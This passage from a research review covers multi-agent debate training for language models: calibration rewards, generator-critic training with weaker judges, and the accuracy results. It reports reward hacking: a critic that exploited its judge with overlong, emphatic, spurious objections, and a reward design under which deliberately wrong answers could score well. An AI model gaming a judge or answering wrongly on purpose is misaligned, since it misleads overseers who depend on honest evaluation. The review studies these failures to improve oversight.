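Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, put calibration into the reward itself. Five copies of a model debated for five rounds without fixed roles, and each gave its answer with a confidence from 0 to 10. If $w$ is that confidence converted to a number between 0 and 1, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for confidence is

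$$r^{\text{conf}} = \frac{\lambda}{R_{\max}}\bigl[z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)\bigr]$$

where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of the bracket is $p\log w + (1-p)\log(1-w)$, which is highest at $w = p$. An agent that is 60% likely to be right expects −0.67 if it states 60% and −0.98 if it states 90%. This corrects the flaw in the policy debaters' payouts, which favoured extreme bets.

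The confidence reward is not enough by itself, because an agent could earn nearly the highest score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with a confidence near zero. The full reward therefore adds a term for being right:

$$r^{\text{total}} = \lambda_1 z + \lambda_2 r^{\text{conf}}$$

The weights matter because the wrong ones can make a deliberate error score better than an honest attempt. If a correct answer earned 1 and the bracketed term counted in full, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could score about 0 by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting almost no confidence in it.

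Zhu and colleagues compared this with training that rewarded only right answers. Both versions started from a varied set of first answers, chosen from ten samples. Adding the confidence reward raised accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons, across two models and eight test sets, though two of the sets are parts of a third. These are the results on professional medicine questions:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
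|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 80.6% | 80.9% |
| Debate without training | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| Debate, trained on right answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Debate, trained on confidence as well | 82.5% | 84.2% |

The researchers also prove that sharing confidence can make debate more than a martingale, so that agents become more likely to be right as they talk. The proof requires discrimination, meaning that more confident answers are right more often, but it would hold even if every stated confidence were too high. The agents were rewarded for calibration, but the main results report only accuracy, so they can't show how well the agents learned it.

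### Does winning debates go with being right?

Other experiments reward debaters for persuading a judge. An early one, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), trained models to debate questions about long texts. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win, but there was no such relationship for models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

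Google DeepMind tested whether training on debates improves the answers themselves. It trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to act as both a generator that solved maths problems and a critic that argued against the solutions. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

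Without the critic, accuracy soon peaked and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with known answers. The stable accuracy may matter more than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but a rebuttal from the generator made up for this. By contrast, rebuttals at test time hardly changed the verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

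The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Even then, according to Google DeepMind, it used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers accept some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. But they also discard any unresolved objections, and the reward doesn't encourage the generator to express those doubts itself.

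A generator can also lose debates while its answers improve. Google DeepMind describes a concurrent experiment in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A low win rate for that generator would have been a misleading sign that its answers were doubtful.

In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, picking the judge's favourite programs lowered accuracy until the researchers added a critic. They also tried a stronger critic, selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's estimate to imitate a critic trained to win. This had no significant effect on accuracy overall, although the experiment was too noisy to rule out a small one.

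One example shows how a critic can win for a partly wrong reason. The problem is to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the answer is 5: one step out, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other neighbour. The proposed program uses a formula that gives 6. One critic also calculated 6, found no working counterexample, and left the judge 59% sure that the program was right. A second critic wrongly claimed that the correct number was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero, which was the right verdict on the program.

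According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques improved the choice of solutions considerably. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems where the defender could reply. The average could also serve as a confidence figure, because one persuasive but mistaken critic would move it less. Neither Arcadia Alignment nor Google DeepMind rewarded calibration or reported a measure of it.
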